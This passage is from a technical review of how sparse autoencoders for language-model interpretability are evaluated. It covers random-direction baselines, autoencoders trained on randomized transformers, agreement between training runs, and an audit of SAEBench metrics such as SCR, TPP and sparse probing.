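which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The calculation by Korznikov and colleagues rules out an exact match with the feature, but the latent can still contain a lot of it.

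In their tests of stricter limits on this freedom, raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. With uniformly random directions that were kept fixed, the scores were 0.43 and 0.56. Probing scores hardly changed. The learned part of each direction therefore seems to account for much of the reconstruction and editing performance, even when it is small.

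#### Where the gaps were not significant

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines. They made 30 comparisons per metric across the two designs, three sites and five types of baseline. The trained autoencoders were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

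The ten RAVEL comparisons without a significant difference included all six with the soft-frozen decoder. The other four were for JumpReLU at layer 19 of Gemma, where even the trained autoencoder scored only 0.51. In Llama, the trained autoencoders scored about 0.53. When full training gives a score this close to that of doing nothing, a small gap is weak evidence about random directions. With only three seeds per version, the tests could also have missed real differences.

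The claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders on editing therefore depends mainly on the softer baseline. The probing result is a bigger problem for the benchmark, since fully frozen dictionaries come close to trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design. They also advise looking at the gap on each metric separately, which is better than declaring an overall match.

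### Scores that ignore the dictionary

The probing result is fairly simple to explain, because sparse probing uses only how strongly the latents activate, which the encoder computes. Automated interpretability uses only the texts on which a latent is active. Neither test uses the dictionary directions, so when the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn what the tests measure.

Chanin showed this with a public Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents. One altered version had its dictionary directions shuffled among the latents, which ruins the reconstruction but leaves the encoder intact. Another had only random weights, with a threshold that gave it about the same L0 as the original. The table gives the average scores from three runs of each test.

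| Test | Original | Shuffled dictionary | Random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

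The frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for the probing and interpretability tests. Its probing accuracy with one latent was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained autoencoder. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. The trained autoencoder's latents averaged 0.90, so learning the encoder evidently makes latents much easier to describe.

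The random autoencoder did worse than the original on every test, but its probing scores were still high. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will happen to track almost any concept. A probing accuracy of 0.74 could therefore look like modest success even when the autoencoder has learned nothing. On automated interpretability, a score of 0.694 is close to what a judge would get by always answering "no" in the standard version of the test.

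### Autoencoders for random transformers

A different control gives the language model random weights and trains the autoencoder normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text for each.

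In one randomized version of the models, every weight matrix was replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. Another version kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model, and randomized the rest. A third used the original models as they were before training. The negative control was a trained model that received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the same word had no consistent representation.

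In their version of automated interpretability, the judge received texts with some tokens marked and used a latent's description to predict whether those tokens activated it. For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized transformers overlapped across layers, while the negative control was near chance. In smaller models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones. Reconstruction scores for trained and randomized transformers were also often similar. Loss recovered wasn't a useful comparison, because a random transformer predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction.

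The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity was spread over tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t in the texts that activate it most. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as it should if latents become more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens.

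These single-token latents may accurately describe a random transformer, because the model receives the same vector each time a token appears and a random network can preserve much of that information. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also suggest that random networks might make their input sparser. The experiment shows that latents can be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing, because the structure is already in the text. It doesn't show that the autoencoders invented structure.

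The paper's earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, put less emphasis on the metrics. Other researchers had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish the two by interpretability scores in one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. In the chess experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, autoencoders recovered most of the board from the trained model and almost nothing from the random one. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from board games because its concepts tend to appear rarely and correspond to particular words.

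The chess result is a good reason to combine random controls with known variables. A trained model has to compute a piece's position from many moves, so a latent can't track the piece just by detecting a single token. Automated interpretability, by contrast, scores a latent for the word "often" as highly as one for an abstract idea if their descriptions are equally accurate.

### Repeated runs on the same data

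If there is one correct dictionary and training finds it, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of independently trained autoencoders. They used the same matching method as the MCC score for synthetic data, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

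Two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained in separate runs on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the overlap was about 30%. Both figures are far above chance, since two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. But most of the latents found in one run would have no close match in the next.

Training more autoencoders helped less than one might expect. In nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would be unmatched in all eight:

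0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013

The instability is therefore concentrated in particular latents. Some turn up in run after run, while a large group is specific to one run.

Some unmatched latents were meaningful, although shared latents had better descriptions on average. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short character sequences inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss latents that people would find useful.

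Agreement between training runs fell as dictionaries grew or as more latents were active, and rose with longer training. Earlier work on ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared between runs, but with smaller dictionaries. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. This seems at odds with the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, where TopK recovered the known features best. Either language-model activations differ from the synthetic data in some important way, or a design can recover more true features and still agree less between runs.

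Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the model's features. Their results are strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as complete, but the model could still have a definite set of features that training fails to find.

#### A more optimistic measure of agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely report agreement between training runs. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), works like the MCC score for synthetic data, but compares two learned dictionaries with each other instead of comparing one with the true features. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders scored 0.80 on language-model activations.

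This doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure, because 0.80 is an average similarity, not a share of latents. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, but also if 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.33. The measure by Paulo and Belrose also requires the encoders to agree. Even so, a value of 0.80 suggests that poor agreement isn't inevitable for TopK.

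Song and colleagues also found that agreement reliably indicated how well known features were recovered in a synthetic test, and that latents in consistent dictionaries tended to have similar descriptions. These findings support using consistency as a check, but it can't be sufficient alone, because two autoencoders with decoders frozen at the same random values would agree perfectly. Ordinary training could also make the same mistake in every run, for example by absorbing a general feature into the same specific latents.

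#### Agreement as the training data grow

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes the amount of data needed for good scores from the amount needed for reproducible latents. The researchers trained four autoencoder designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations. They compared each autoencoder with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B, where "same partner" means only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree.

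| Training activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction improved much less with more data. For one ReLU autoencoder with 16,384 latents, loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million. This autoencoder had about 1,300 to 1,400 active latents in a 2,304-dimensional space, so its good reconstruction is unsurprising. But loss recovered was also close to the reference for the BatchTopK autoencoders, whose latents matched far less often. Scores for absorption, interpretability and editing often went up and down as the data increased.

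Independent runs might agree less than the table suggests, because the runs compared here appear to have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of latents, and in two of them both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. One of these pairs has an average similarity below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, so its latents may have been paired mainly because of their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose had raised a related problem with Gemma Scope, where every autoencoder started from the same random seed.

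The other problem is that the length of training is unclear. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of training steps and used each selected activation only once, but these can't both be true if the batch size was constant. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, the rise in agreement could be due to either more training or more data.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove when training runs should eventually agree perfectly. In outline, the runs must minimize the same loss, have enough data to estimate it accurately and come close to its minimum, and every dictionary at that minimum must contain the same features. The theory of competing dictionaries puts the last condition in doubt. If several dictionaries have equally low loss, more data won't ensure that the runs learn the same one.

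A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues offers a less pessimistic account of the unstable latents. It found that they contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and tended to lie in small subspaces that reappeared between runs. Different runs may therefore capture the same relevant part of activation space but divide it differently, as could happen with the overlapping groups of names in the IOI task. These differences may be harmless to a researcher who wants to remove a whole subspace, but they matter more to one who wants to name a single latent and treat it as a unit of the model.

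### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Even if training always gave the same latents, an unreliable benchmark could rank designs wrongly. In May 2026, Chanin tested six of the evaluations in *SAEBench* against five criteria. A good metric should

1. track the true quality of an autoencoder where this is known;
2. improve as the autoencoder trains;
3. give nearly the same score when someone repeats the test with another random seed;
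4. differ between autoencoders by much more than it fluctuates between checkpoints of one run;
5. rank autoencoders the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

The six metrics were automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version of sparse probing, sae-probes, uses the 113 tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the older version's five datasets. It also uses cross-validation to set the strength of the probes' regularization penalty, testing several strengths on held-out data.

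#### Noise from repeating a test

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents. Since nothing about the autoencoder changed, any difference in its scores had to come from the test. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, a single comparison between two autoencoders needs a difference of about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

to be significant at the 5% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores contain noise, and 2.78 allows for the uncertainty of estimating s from only five runs.

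| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation as share of mean | Difference needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
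| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the difference needed is almost as large as the score. This is partly because TPP scores are close to zero, but averaging several runs would be necessary in any case. The pattern was similar for three other public autoencoders, including ones for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B.

#### Scores that fall during training

Next, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B and evaluated them at 27 checkpoints after training began. Most scores rose as training continued. TPP rose when the test removed up to 10 latents, but fell for all four autoencoders when it removed 50 or more. At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

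Chanin treats these declines as clear failures of the metrics, since they imply that an autoencoder gets worse with training. This is probably right, but autoencoders can get worse with training. In *Sparse but Wrong*, training moved them away from the correct dictionary when L0 was too low, so a valid metric would have fallen too. A declining score is therefore a reason to suspect the metric, but a test with known features is needed to support that suspicion.

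#### Very different and very similar autoencoders

The metrics agreed reasonably well on the four autoencoders in this experiment, which differed in design and sparsity. Chanin ranked the autoencoders by each metric and found an average correlation of 0.44 across all pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

A second group contained four kinds of Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many nested groups of latents the training used at each step. The average correlation was 0.08. Even within the original sparse probing test, the rankings for one latent and for ten had a correlation of −0.4. This result is particularly discouraging because researchers usually compare such small variations when they try to improve a design. With only four autoencoders to rank, though, each correlation is a rough estimate.

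Chanin trained each Matryoshka variant from three random seeds to see how much of the variation in scores came from the design. The choice of variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of 34 scores, a level that noise alone would almost never reach. The seven were squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of latents still alive, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one and five latents. On nine other scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant scored best with each seed. With four variants, this would often happen by chance, so it illustrates the noise but adds little independent evidence.

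#### A perfect dictionary with a mediocre score

Chanin used 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench, where the features are known, to test whether scores track true quality. The synthetic tasks imitate the real benchmarks. A probing task might be to detect one particular feature or a combination of features, since a human concept may not correspond to just one. For comparison, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder whose 4,096 latents matched the directions and exact strengths of the most common features.

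The next table gives the correlation between each score and MCC, which measures how well the dictionary matches the true directions. The three columns correspond to the number of latents the test uses or removes, which is 1, 4 and 16 for probing and 10, 100 and 500 for the others.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probing for single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
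| Probing for combinations, some features outside the dictionary | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, features the dictionary should cover | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the dictionary | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing does fairly well, but it stops distinguishing between good autoencoders. With 16 latents, almost all of them exceeded 0.99 accuracy for single features, while their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP tracked quality better for features the dictionary was too small to cover, which suggests it responds partly to how features mix.

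At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR had a seemingly acceptable correlation of 0.65, but it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so removing ten also removes others that the classifier may need. This could also help explain why better autoencoders got lower SCR scores when the test removed 500 latents. A designer who tries to maximize SCR could move away from the right dictionary.

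Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP to compare autoencoders. Passing a simple sanity check, such as the earlier experiment with random weights, isn't enough to validate a metric. SCR correctly fell to zero for a random autoencoder but still failed to identify a perfect one.

### Why squared error was the steadiest measure

Chanin also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each metric, defined as the spread between autoencoders' average scores divided by the fluctuation between checkpoints of the same run. For the four very different autoencoders, the ratio was 14.2 for squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Squared error also ranked the four similar Matryoshka variants in the same order for all three training seeds.

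Squared error is easy to measure precisely. It is averaged over many activations, each with 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, and training reduces it directly. Other tests have additional sources of randomness, such as a small set of datasets, probe training, a random sample of latents or a language model's judgement. The sae-probes results suggest that using more datasets could reduce this noise.

Squared error can be measured precisely, but it doesn't measure how well an autoencoder recovers true features. Among the Matryoshka variants, the one with the fewest nested groups always had the lowest squared error, because extra groups usually make the full reconstruction worse. Squared error reliably captures this loss but doesn't measure whether the groups improve the latents. In the SynthSAEBench experiments, Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but some of the worst feature recovery,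 a mismatch that more careful measurement of its error wouldn't have removed.

Chanin makes the same point about all repeatable metrics. An arbitrary function of the latents could give identical scores every time and clearly separate different autoencoders without measuring anything useful.

### Limits of the audit

The experiments on training and on differences between autoencoders all used one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin trained each of the four very different autoencoders only once, so the differences between designs may be partly due to chance. The Matryoshka variants had three runs each, the minimum for separating the effect of the design from that of the random seed. They were trained on only 300 million tokens, which may not have been enough for them to converge.

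The synthetic results also depend on how common the features are and how much their strengths vary. When Chanin changed these settings, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though with only five trained autoencoders per setting. This is further evidence that SCR is fragile, but it also means the favourable results for probing might not hold for every set of features. Chanin counted a metric as successful if it tracked either MCC or F1, which measures whether latents are active at the right times. Probing with 16 latents passed for single features because it tracked MCC, but its correlation with F1 was −0.22.

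The audit left out the absorption metric, because it diagnoses a specific failure, and the unlearning metric, because it requires a different kind of model. It also did not test automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because they need real text or a real language model. RAVEL's low noise therefore shows that its scores are repeatable, but they could still consistently favour the wrong autoencoder.
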